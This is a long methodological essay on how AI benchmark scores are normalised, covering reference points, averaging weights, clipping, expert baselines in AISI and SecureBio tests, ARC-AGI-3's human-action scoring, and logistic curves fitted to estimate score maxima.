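In the first row, a 10% gain in the raw score looks like a fall because the upper reference grew by 25%. When the lower reference is zero, the normalised score rises only if the raw score grows by a larger factor than the upper reference. In the second row, normalisation hides a real fall. For this to happen, the upper reference must also fall, which could happen if a tester withdraws an invalid record or switches to a weaker target model.

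Fixing this takes almost no work. Normalised against the new reference, the old model scores 50/75, or 0.67, and the rise to 0.73 is visible again. But a reader can do this only if the tester has published the raw scores or both sets of references.

Some scales are designed to shift as the best score improves. For measures with no natural maximum, *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) sets the upper reference at 1.25 times the best observed score, so the record holder always gets 80 points out of 100. If the record rises from 400 to 500, the old leader drops from 80 to 64. A line plotting each leader's score at the time it took the lead therefore stays flat at 80 while the raw scores rise.

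*TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, gives the best model in each setting a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, so adding a model can change the other models' scores. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) sets the reference points separately for its main comparison and for its ablations, which are experiments on altered versions of the method. The same raw score can therefore have two normalised values in that paper.

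Using a different reference for each competitor causes the same problem, even when all are measured on the same date. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) describes a case from processor design, where researchers divide each design's speed on several cores by its speed on one core. A design that is faster in both set-ups can still get the lower score, because it reaches a shared bottleneck sooner. AI testers would risk the same error if they divided each model's score with tools by its own score without them.

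Even a fixed reference score is measured with error. Reflection's confidence intervals hold the references fixed and so omit this error. If two reference models are measured 5 points apart and each score is uncertain by 2 points, the true gap could be anything from 1 to 9 points, and the normalised scores would stretch or shrink accordingly.

### How averages favour tests with a narrow range

An average of normalised scores contains weights that nobody may have chosen. Reflection averaged Beam's normalised scores within each category of tests and then averaged the categories. One extra raw point on a test therefore adds

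1 / (number of categories × tests in its category × gap between the references)

to the overall score. The first two terms are a deliberate policy of equal weights. The third gives more influence per point to a test whose references are close together.

Suppose test P has references of 20 and 80, and test Q has references of 70 and 75.

| Model | P, raw | Q, raw | Raw average | P, normalised | Q, normalised | Normalised average |
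|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 74 | 62 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| New | 62 | 72 | 67 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The new model gains 12 points on P and loses 2 on Q. Its raw average rises but its normalised average falls, because normalisation makes a point on Q count 12 times as much as a point on P. That weighting may be justified if a point on Q is much harder to gain. But if Q has only 100 questions, the fall in the normalised average comes from two questions.

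Liu and colleagues measured this effect with twelve agents on an earlier version of their test. They replaced the usual scoring with a scale on which the supplied program scored zero and the best speed-up any agent had achieved on that task scored one. The best speed-up was 89.46-fold on one task and 1.002-fold on another, so saving 0.2% of the running time scored the same as saving 99%. On a third task, the whole scale from zero to one covered about 2% of the running time, about as much as the measured speed of an unchanged program varied in their calibration runs.

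The top two agents and the last one kept their ranks, but others changed rank. GLM-5.3 led GLM-5.3-Flash by 28.1% to 27.3% on the original scale, but GLM-5.3-Flash led by 53.4% to 48.0% on the new one.

With a best-to-worst scale like that of *TML-Bench*, a third model's scores can change which of two others ranks higher, even if the raw scores of those two stay the same. Suppose model X scores 60 and 40 on two tests, and model Y scores 50 on both. If the third model scores 55 and 0, the normalised averages are 0.90 for X and 0.50 for Y. If it scores 0 and 45, they are 0.50 for X and 0.92 for Y.

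The geometric mean avoids part of the problem. It multiplies the scores and takes a root, so if the tester divides every model's score on a test by the same reference, that reference cancels out when the models are compared, as both Liu and colleagues and *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* point out. This works only if the scores are above zero and the tester doesn't subtract another reference before dividing. It would not work for Beam's scale, which allows negative values.

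Equal weights can also be uneven because closely related tests gain influence as their number grows, as Lin and Lin (2026) note in *Balance of Benchmarks*. When they added copies of existing tests to a collection of 148, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in an equally weighted ranking. Giving less weight to tests with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places. Reflection's categories offer some similar protection, since a tenth coding test takes weight from the other nine coding tests and not from safety.

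### What clipping hides

When the range between reference points is narrow, limiting scores can keep any single test from pulling the average too far. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, measures progress from a baseline to a known good result and limits scores to between −1 and 1. It cites small gaps between the two references as the reason. Without the limits, a result 2 points below the baseline would score −20 on a task with a gap of 0.1 points, and would outweigh the other tasks in the average.

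Capping scores at 1 hides a drop in performance from far above the known result to just above it. *AgentHPOBench* partly addresses this by also reporting how often agents beat the baseline.

Clipping at zero hides falls at the bottom. Liu and colleagues give a correct program the score

max(0, 1 − T/B)

where T is its running time and B is the running time of the supplied program. Incorrect programs get zero. In the version with twelve agents, 98 of 384 runs scored zero: 59 gave wrong results, and 39 were correct but no faster. An agent that used to leave a program's speed unchanged and now makes it run half as fast gets zero both times.

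Replacing negative scores with zero also biases averages upwards. On the running example's test, blind guessers have an average chance-corrected score of zero, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Once the negative scores become zero, the unlucky guessers no longer balance the lucky ones, and the average rises to about 1.3%. On a 50-question test, it would rise to about 3.3%. A model that only guesses could therefore appear to have a little ability on a suite of short, hard tests.

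Values outside the range are sometimes the first sign of a mistake. In *Large-scale Repository Engineering*, one scoring method divides the number of tests a generated package passes by the number the reference solution passes. On one task the ratio reached 1.167, because the two counts can cover different sets of tests. Capping the ratio at 1 would have made this look like an ordinary perfect score.

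Clipping and subtraction had little effect on the main comparison in that work. Under four scoring rules, its own method's average score ranged from 0.459 to 0.524, but its lead over a rival method stayed between 0.102 and 0.106. A tester can show whether clipping affects the result by running the same check and reporting how many values hit each limit. Keeping every value, as Reflection does, avoids losing information but lets one extreme test skew the average, so readers also need the individual test scores.

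## Using human experts as the baseline

An expert baseline helps policymakers interpret a raw score. A score of 61% on a biology test looks strong once they know that people with biology PhDs scored about 38% on the same questions. The baseline also shows when AI models overtake experts, which matters for policy. In AISI's tests, models first outperformed PhD-level biologists on open-ended questions in early 2024, experts on troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024, and experts on troubleshooting questions with images in mid-2025.

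AISI describes automated question tests as easy to deploy but sometimes difficult to interpret. A human score on the same questions makes the results easier to interpret, though how much it helps depends on the quality of the human data. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They consider baselines vital for policymakers but conclude that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support many claims of "super-human" performance.

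### Converting AISI's scores back to raw scores

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI plots its biology and chemistry results as expert-relative scores. If s is the model's raw score and e is the experts' score, the expert-relative score is

x = (s − e) / e

Here the lower reference is the expert score and the upper reference is twice the expert score. A model level with the experts gets 0, and one that gets nothing right gets −1. Rearranging the formula gives the raw score:

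s = e × (1 + x)

| AISI result | Expert score | Expert-relative score | Calculation | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, 2022 | 38% | −0.4 | 38 × 0.6 | 22.8% |
| Biology questions, 2025 | 38% | +0.6 | 38 × 1.6 | 60.8% |
| Biology troubleshooting, best models | 44% | almost +0.9 | 44 × 1.9 | about 83% |

These scores are relative differences, not percentage points, because 40 points below 38% would be −2% and 90 points above 44% would be 134%. In the troubleshooting result, 44% is the experts' score, as the chart's caption shows. Readers could mistake it for the models' score because AISI puts "absolute score 44%" in brackets directly after the models' result.

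AISI's chart caption gives the biology baseline as 38%, but AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the average for biology PhD holders as 40–50%. The range may be rounded to cover both question sets, since the chemistry experts scored 48%. If the biology baseline were 45%, +0.6 would mean a raw score of 72%. The caption is the safer source because it gives the number used in the chart.

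These figures cover models released up to October 2025. AISI planned to publish new editions regularly, but in October 2026 it was still directing website visitors to the first.

### The highest possible score depends on the experts

The lowest expert-relative score is always −100%. The highest is (100 − e)/e, where e is the experts' score in per cent, so it falls as e rises. The table applies this to five of AISI's baselines, including two of its three image-based tasks.

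| Test | Expert score | Value of one raw point | Raw score needed for +50% | Score for a perfect paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 2.6% | 57% | +163% |
| Image task, lowest baseline | 42% | 2.4% | 63% | +138% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 2.3% | 66% | +127% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | 2.1% | 72% | +108% |
| Image task, highest baseline | 64% | 1.6% | 96% | +56% |

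A model at +50% relative to the expert score still gets 43% of the biology questions wrong, but it gets only 4% wrong on the last image task, where it has little room left to improve. On World-Class Biology, where Reflection gives an expert score of 14%, a perfect score would be +614%.

This affects how to interpret AISI's remark that chemistry is quickly catching up with biology. A model that scored 61% on both question sets would be about 60% above the expert baseline in biology and 27% above it in chemistry. Whether that gap is real depends on why the chemistry experts scored higher. If the chemistry questions were easier, the adjustment correctly accounts for that, but if AISI happened to recruit a stronger panel of chemists, the gap comes from the recruitment.

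Percentage gains also look small on tests that experts find easy. If experts score 90%, a model that makes no mistakes is only 11% better. Comparing error rates gives a different picture of the same data. In biology troubleshooting, the experts got 56% wrong and the best models about 17%, so the models made less than a third as many errors.

### An error in the expert score moves the whole curve

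An expert baseline is an estimate from a limited number of people. Suppose nine experts averaged 38% and their individual scores had a standard deviation of 9 points. The standard error of the average would be 3 points, so a baseline of 35% or 41% would also be plausible.

| Raw score | Baseline 35% | Baseline 38% | Baseline 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.8% | −35% | −40% | −44% |
| 60.8% | +74% | +60% | +48% |

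The spread is wider for the better model because the same error in e multiplies a larger score. It is wider still when experts score low. Beam's 37.9% on World-Class Biology is 171% above the expert score of 14%, but an error of up to 3 points in either direction in the expert score could put that figure anywhere from 123% to 245%.

An error in a shared baseline does not change any reversals, but it can change the date on which models appear to overtake experts. If biology scores rose steadily from 23% to 61% over three years, a baseline 3 points higher would make that date about three months later.

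AISI's error bars, like Reflection's, leave out the uncertainty in the expert baseline, because AISI calculates them from the variation in a model's success rate across tasks. A tester can include this uncertainty by resampling the experts along with the questions, or show it by drawing the expert line as a band.

### Who the experts were and how they took the test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report details that can affect the human baseline. These include the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

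AISI's experts held PhDs or had equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know little about laboratory technique, so including policy specialists may lower the baseline. Suppose a panel of 20 has 15 laboratory scientists who average 42% and five policy specialists who average 26%. The panel averages 38%, so a model that scores 60.8% is 60% above the panel's average but 45% above the scientists' average.

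Specialisation also matters within a science. If every expert answers every question, the baseline measures one scientist working mostly outside their own field. Giving each question to specialists in its topic brings the baseline closer to what a well-chosen panel could do. A model may beat the single scientist long before it beats the panel, and a government with a network of advisers may care more about the panel.

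Time, tools and pay affect how hard experts try and how much they can look up. An expert who works from memory for two minutes per question will probably do worse than one with a search engine and an afternoon. Either condition is acceptable, but a chart that compares a model with web search to an expert without it should make the difference clear.

Testers also summarise human results in different ways. SecureBio compares models with the median expert on ABC-Bench, its set of tasks involving software tools, but uses percentiles on its question tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify summarising human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they use for the model. This rule is useful because a tester who has already seen the results could otherwise choose the statistic that gives the result they prefer.

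### Expert percentiles stop at the best expert

An expert percentile is the share of experts whom a model outperforms. Unlike an average, it reflects the spread among experts, but it is not a linear rescaling of the raw score. Suppose ten experts score 12, 17, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 27, 30 and 41%, and a developer releases five models in turn.

| Model's raw score | Change (points) | Expert percentile |
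|---|---|---|
| 19% | – | 20th |
| 25% | +6 | 70th |
| 40% | +15 | 90th |
| 60% | +20 | 100th |
| 50% | −10 | 100th |

The smallest gain produces the biggest jump in percentile because it moves the model past a cluster of experts. The last model is clearly worse than the one before it, but its percentile is the same.

Models have already reached the top of the percentile scale on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0%, which put it at the 100th percentile, so a later model could score up to 48 points higher without raising the percentile. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier reached the 100th percentile with a lower raw score. If OpenAI's next model dropped to Gemini's score, the percentile chart would show no change. SecureBio avoids this problem by publishing a chart of raw scores beside the percentiles.

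The percentile also depends on how much of the test each expert took. SecureBio often assigns experts only some of the questions. On World Class Bio, the checkpoint outperformed every expert except one, who had answered two questions. Someone with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly would get both right 16% of the time, so a perfect score on two questions is weak evidence of ability. Very short attempts widen the range of human scores in both directions. A tester can reduce the problem by setting a minimum number of questions and comparing the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered.

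### Counting human actions in ARC-AGI-3

People can also serve as a baseline for how efficiently a model learns. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of 135 simple games, each with several levels, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI. Players are not told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by playing. The foundation counts the actions a model takes to finish each level and compares this with the number people needed. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action.

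If h is the human baseline and a is the model's number of actions, the score for a completed level is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%. With a baseline of 10 actions, this gives:

| Model's actions | Score without the cap | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400% | 115% |
| 9 | 123% | 115% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | 59% | 59% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 50 | 4% | 4% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* averages the level scores within each game, giving level 5 five times the weight of level 1. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes four of five levels gets at most 67%. The total score is the average of all game scores.

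The published scoring rules are inconsistent in two places, which matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the scores. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio of human to model actions (h/a) at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132% on a level, but the report's text and the online documentation both give a maximum of 115%. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human, so an official run cannot produce a level score between 0 and 4%. Yet both documents give the example of a model that takes 100 actions where the human took ten and scores 1%.

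The foundation originally set h at the second-best result among ten first-time players. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it left out the top player to exclude outliers while keeping a realistic standard of competent play. Critics objected that the second-best of ten is not a typical person, and that a model that took 13 actions where a person took ten lost 41% of the marks. They also pointed out that the instructions told the models to win but did not mention saving moves. However, the foundation gave people the same instructions and paid them for solving games, with no bonus for efficiency, which weakens this last objection.

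ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation changed the scoring after nearly a million submitted results. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach, so a baseline close to the record rewarded luck. The foundation changed the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so a strong player could make up for one poor level. In a five-level game, someone who earns the maximum on the first four levels and 50% on the last now scores 93%, up from 83% under the old cap.

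The foundation estimated that the two changes added about half a percentage point to human and AI scores. That is small for a human player but large relative to the best AI model's score at launch, which was only 0.50%. The foundation kept the squaring because it said a linear score would give half marks for taking twice as many actions and make near-human play harder to distinguish from much worse play.

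The new baseline is still more demanding than a median of all players would be, because it includes only people who completed the level. In the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 players finished the game bp35. When two or three people finish a level, the baseline under the foundation's median rule is the second-best result, as it was under the old rule. This happens on the final level of five of the public games, and the final level carries the most weight.

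Similarly, the claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people solved each one, and the foundation revised or dropped games that failed this requirement. A total score of 100% therefore represents finishing every level at the typical pace of the people who finished it, which is well above the performance of the average visitor to the testing centre.

The foundation documents its testing conditions unusually well. The players were members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received $115–140 for attending and $5 for each game they solved, with a hard limit of 30 minutes per game. Some rushed through, abandoning hard games to try more of the easy ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions. This is reasonable if those players misunderstood the incentive, but it also makes the remaining group look more capable.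 (The technical report counts 486 participants and the later data release 458.)

By September 2026, a model had nearly reached the maximum score of 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% at its highest reasoning setting, when the software running the test preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. A successor that used 10% fewer actions than the human baseline on every level would score 100% despite being much less efficient than Astra, so readers need the action counts to see such a drop in efficiency.

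At the same setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The human baseline was identical in both tests. The first arrangement seems closer to human conditions because people remember earlier moves without effort, while the second gives every developer's model the same interface. ARC Prize reports both scores, and the 36-point difference shows that testing people and a model under "the same conditions" can be interpreted in ways that produce very different results.

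### Calibrating scales to the world population

A model's lead over biology PhDs is not directly comparable with its lead over visitors to a testing centre. One solution is to use the same broad group for every test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the AI system. This baseline suits tests of general mental abilities, but on specialist biology it would produce very large relative scores. If the sample scored 5%, a model that scored 61% would be 1,120% above the baseline.

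Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a logarithmic scale based on the whole world's population. If p is the share of people in the world who could answer a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand could answer is at level 3. A new and harder test can extend the same scale, whereas an expert baseline has to be collected again for every test.

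Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p. They start with questions from school assessments and cognitive tests with known human success rates. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and types of knowledge. They give a language model the observed success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and ask it to predict the rate for the world population, allowing for differences such as age, schooling and language. Finally, they adjust the base of each scale to fit these estimates.

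Romero and colleagues check the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's and comparing the predictions with the real figures. They report low errors for their best versions. This is encouraging for school mathematics and general reasoning, but weak evidence about questions that perhaps one person in 100,000 could answer, because a sample of ordinary test-takers would contain hardly anyone who could. With a base of 10, an estimate wrong by a factor of ten moves a question by a full level.

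A world scale also doesn't address the usual question in misuse testing. A government that wants to know whether a model could replace a trained virologist's advice needs to know how virologists do on the same test, however rare they are in the population.

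## Normalising to a fitted or extrapolated endpoint

A tester with no expert score and no reliable estimate of the best attainable score can estimate an upper reference from the models' own results. The tester fits a curve that levels off to those results, takes its plateau, L, as the maximum, and divides every raw score by L. A normalised score of 80% means that a model scored 80% of the estimated maximum.

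The maximum is a fitted endpoint, so no model has reached it. In the running example, if L = 65%, model F's raw score of 60% is 92% of the maximum, and the test looks nearly saturated. If L = 90%, the same score is only 67% of the maximum. If the tester also uses the chance score as the lower reference, the two figures fall to 88% and 54%.

### The four-parameter logistic

The usual choice is an S-shaped curve called the four-parameter logistic:

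s(t) = f + (L − f) / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the release date or the logarithm of the computing power. The curve starts near the lower level f and rises towards the upper level L. At the midpoint m it is halfway between the two and rising fastest, and k sets how steep the rise is. Testers fit these four parameters to the data, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors. They often fix f at zero or at the chance score, which leaves three to estimate.

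Six models are too few to determine L in the running example. Suppose they were released at equal intervals and the tester fixes f at 25%, the chance score. The best-fitting curve with L = 65% misses the scores by 4.0 points (root mean square), and the best-fitting curve with L = 90% misses them by 5.2 points. Each score has a standard error of almost 3 points from the choice of questions alone, so this difference is too small to rule out 90%.

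### Why early results say little about the maximum

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the formula is much larger than 1. With f at zero, the curve is then approximately

s ≈ L × e^(−km) × e^(kt)

We can estimate k from how fast the scores grow, and we can estimate the product L × e^(−km), but we can't estimate L and m separately, because doubling L and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/k gives almost the same early curve. The table shows this for two curves with k = 1 per year. The first has its midpoint at year 4, and the second has twice the maximum and a midpoint about eight months later.

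| Year | Score if L = 45% | Score if L = 90% | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 51.9 | 19.0 |
| 6 | 39.6 | 70.8 | 31.2 |

On a 300-question test, a score near 13% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A tester could not tell these curves apart until after year 3, by which time a model on the lower curve is 27% of the way to its maximum. In practice the tester also has to estimate k, and a slightly different k can account for part of the gap between the curves.

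METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, does not fit a logistic to its own results. One reason, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that small differences in data from the left side of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning very different values of L.

Data that reach the bend still leave a wide margin. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives a rule of thumb from simulations that he and Alain Debecker published in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, based on some 35,000 fits. If the data cover about half of the S-curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the estimated maximum is uncertain by 20% at 95% confidence. Applied to L = 65%, that gives a range from 52% to 78%, and model F could be anywhere from 77% to 115% of the way. (Model E's score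 of 62% makes the bottom of the range implausible, but does nothing to narrow the top.)

Fitted maximums also tend to be too low. Modis, who had by then fitted S-curves for 22 years, found that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. His own forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, although he had tried to correct for this bias. On an evaluation chart, a maximum that is too low makes every normalised score too high, so the test looks closer to saturation than it is. Modis compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest maximum that seems reasonable. This is sensible for a forecaster, but a tester who publishes only the chosen value hides how much judgement went into it.

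A curve with no maximum sometimes fits as well as one with a plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits scores during reinforcement learning with a logistic curve and with a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. Both explain over 99% of the variation on average. Extrapolating to as much as about twice the computing power worked well on mathematics but was less reliable on coding and planning. The plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most research groups can afford, so a group that stops earlier would be dividing its scores by an estimated plateau that its data barely constrain.

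### An error in the maximum moves every point

If L is 10% too low, every normalised score is about 11% too high. The table shows the six models at three values of L, with zero as the lower reference.

| Model | Raw score (%) | L = 65% | L = 75% | L = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 46.2 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| B | 41 | 63.1 | 54.7 | 45.6 |
| C | 55 | 84.6 | 73.3 | 61.1 |
| D | 50 | 76.9 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
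| E | 62 | 95.4 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| F | 60 | 92.3 | 80.0 | 66.7 |

Every column has the same order, the same two reversals and the same doubling from A to F. The columns give different estimates of how much progress remains, which is what the normalisation was supposed to show.

Ordinary error bars represent this badly. Suppose L is 75% with a standard error of 7.5 points, and a model's F is 80%. If the error bars include only the sampling error in the model's score, the standard error of F is 3.8 points. Including the error in L raises it to 8.8 points. Testing more models under the same L would not average out the error in L, because it shifts every model's F in the same direction.

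Adding the error in L to each bar separately, however, makes differences between models look less certain than they are. The standard errors would be 8.3 points for C and 7.7 for D. A reader who treated these as independent would calculate a standard error of 11.3 points for the difference, and might dismiss the fall of 6.7 points from C to D as noise. But most of the error in L cancels when two models are compared using the same L. The correct standard error is about 5.5 points, nearly all of it from sampling, so the fall is still uncertain on a single run.

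As with an expert baseline, resampling works better. The tester repeatedly draws a new random set of questions, scores all the models on it, refits the maximum, L, and divides the scores by the new value. This also accounts for lucky results, which raise both a model's score and L because the highest scores help determine L. The tester can then report one interval for L and separate intervals for the differences between models.

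### One maximum for all models, or one for each

Dividing every score by the same L keeps every reversal, as long as the tester rescales the old scores whenever a new model changes L. If a model G scored 78%, F's normalised score would have to fall from 92% to 77% or less.

Using a separate L for each model can remove reversals completely. In an invented example, a tester runs two models at budgets of 1, 10 and 100 million tokens and fits a curve to each. The fitted maximum is 50% for the older model and 40% for the newer one.

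| Budget (tokens) | Older, raw (%) | Newer, raw (%) | Older, normalised | Newer, normalised | Newer, using the older model's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 10 million | 35 | 28 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 100 million | 45 | 36 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The newer model scores lower at every budget, by 4, 7 and 9 points, yet the two normalised curves are identical. The decline shows up only in L, so readers can't see it on a chart that doesn't print L. Normalising hides a fall in score if the fitted maximum drops by the same proportion, and turns it into a rise if the maximum drops by a larger one. With a maximum of 38%, the newer model's normalised scores would be 0.42, 0.74 and 0.95, and it would appear to be ahead at every budget.

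Separate maxima are also less certain, because each depends on one model's results. A logistic with f fixed at zero has three values to estimate, so it can pass through all three of a model's scores, leaving no errors from which to judge the fit. For the newer model, this curve has a maximum of 40.9%, close to the rounded 40% above. The next table changes only the newer model's score at the largest budget.

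| Newer model's score at 100 million tokens | Fitted maximum | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 36.4% | 93% |
| 36% | 40.9% | 88% |
| 38% | 47.1% | 81% |

A higher last point lowers the normalised score, because it makes the curve look further from levelling off. A model that stops improving early gets a high normalised score, because its results are already close to its low fitted maximum. The normalised score measures how flat the curve has become and doesn't show which model is more capable.

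### Maxima fitted to record scores

Published evaluations that carry out the whole procedure are hard to find. AISI, SecureBio and Moonshot do not use it for the misuse results described earlier, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* uses the highest observed score instead of a fitted one. Several works do fit a maximum, and their results give some idea of how reliable a fitted maximum is.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studies whether AI models have a general ability that shows up across many tests. As background, Krakauer fits a logistic, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S-curve) and a straight line to the record scores on five well-known tests. He chooses between them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

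| Test | Number of points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Fitted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

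On two of the five tests, a straight line fits better, so there is no maximum to divide by. On HumanEval, the fitted maximum is an impossible 104%, and dividing by it would give a perfect score a normalised value of 96%.

Models had passed Krakauer's plausible-looking maximum of 92% for GPQA Diamond by March 2026, about three months after his data end in December 2025. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post from that March, discusses a chart on which the best scores on the test are about 94%, which is 102% of his maximum.

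Krakauer gives no intervals for these maxima, and they would be wide. On MMLU, the logistic has four parameters fitted to seven points, and its AIC is only 1.1 better than that of a straight line, which has no maximum. A standard correction for small samples adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the AIC, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of points. If Krakauer's figures are uncorrected, applying it gives the straight line the lower AIC on MMLU and HumanEval as well. The logistic keeps a small lead on GPQA Diamond, 30.0 to 32.0, but loses it if the amount of noise counts as another parameter. So few points cannot locate a maximum, though the straight line is not a good forecast either, since it would soon pass 100%.

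The choice of data also affects the fit. Krakauer fits his curves to the best score so far, so a lucky score stays in the series until a better one replaces it. Percentage scores have a known limit, either 100% or the share of questions with sound answers. Gains have to slow as scores approach that limit, so a bend in the curve may show that a test is running out of unsolved questions rather than that models are improving more slowly.

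These weaknesses barely affect Krakauer's main argument, because it relies on correlations between tests and he does not divide any scores by these maxima. He does rescale his measure of general ability, setting the weakest of 19 models to 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, to 100, so the upper endpoint is an observed result rather than a fitted one. On this scale, GPT-4 gets 58 and GPT-4o gets 86.

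### Maxima with intervals

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) treat a fitted maximum much more carefully. They study how well one language model can convey a concept, such as "joke ends with surprise", to another. The first model labels a set of texts according to the concept. The second is given the labelled texts and writes a guess at the rule behind the labels. The score measures how well that rule reproduces the first model's labels on new texts.

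They did this for 1,270 concepts with 14 models of different sizes, and plotted each concept's scores against a measure of the models' general capability. For each concept they fitted a straight line and a logistic with a lower level of zero, and used the small-sample version of AIC to choose between them. They then sorted the curves into three groups:

| Group | Rule | Concepts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
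| Rising | the straight line fits better | 884 | 70% |
| Reaches | the logistic fits better and its maximum is not clearly below the threshold | 321 | 25% |
| Bounded | the logistic fits better and the whole 95% interval for its maximum is below the threshold | 65 | 5% |

The threshold is the score that the three best models achieved on simple rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

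This procedure gives no maximum for 70% of the 1,270 curves, whereas a tester who fitted a logistic to every curve would have produced a maximum for each and divided by it. Under this procedure, a concept also counts as bounded only if there is enough evidence that progress will stop. If the threshold is 0.7 and a concept's maximum is estimated at 0.5 with an interval from 0.3 to 0.9, the concept does not count as bounded, because the interval extends above 0.7.

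Spangher and colleagues tested the curves by leaving out the most capable model, refitting, and predicting its score. The median error was 0.062, about 9% of the true value. Fitting a straight line to every concept gave 0.075, and fitting a logistic to every concept gave 0.051. The logistic predicted the next point best even when fitted to curves that showed no clear levelling off, so good predictions one step ahead are not evidence that the estimated maximum is right.

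A second check went further beyond the data by testing GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, on the 65 bounded concepts. All 65 stayed below the threshold. This supports the claim that those curves level off below it, but does not confirm the exact height of each maximum, which a tester would need for normalisation.

### A fitted slowdown that did not happen

A fitted maximum can also lead to a claim about when progress slows. METR summarises a model's ability by fitting a curve to its chance of success on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. In 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data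 support a slowdown just as well.

A logistic curve fitted to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, at 6 June 2025. The fit was published in February 2026, so by this estimate growth had already stopped accelerating.

A logistic that starts from zero reaches exactly half its maximum at the inflection point, so we can use the estimated inflection date to work out the maximum it implies. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passed close to that value, its maximum can't have been much more than twice that, or 4.6 hours.

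Later models far exceeded the implied maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours in May 2026. By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, almost six times the implied maximum, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

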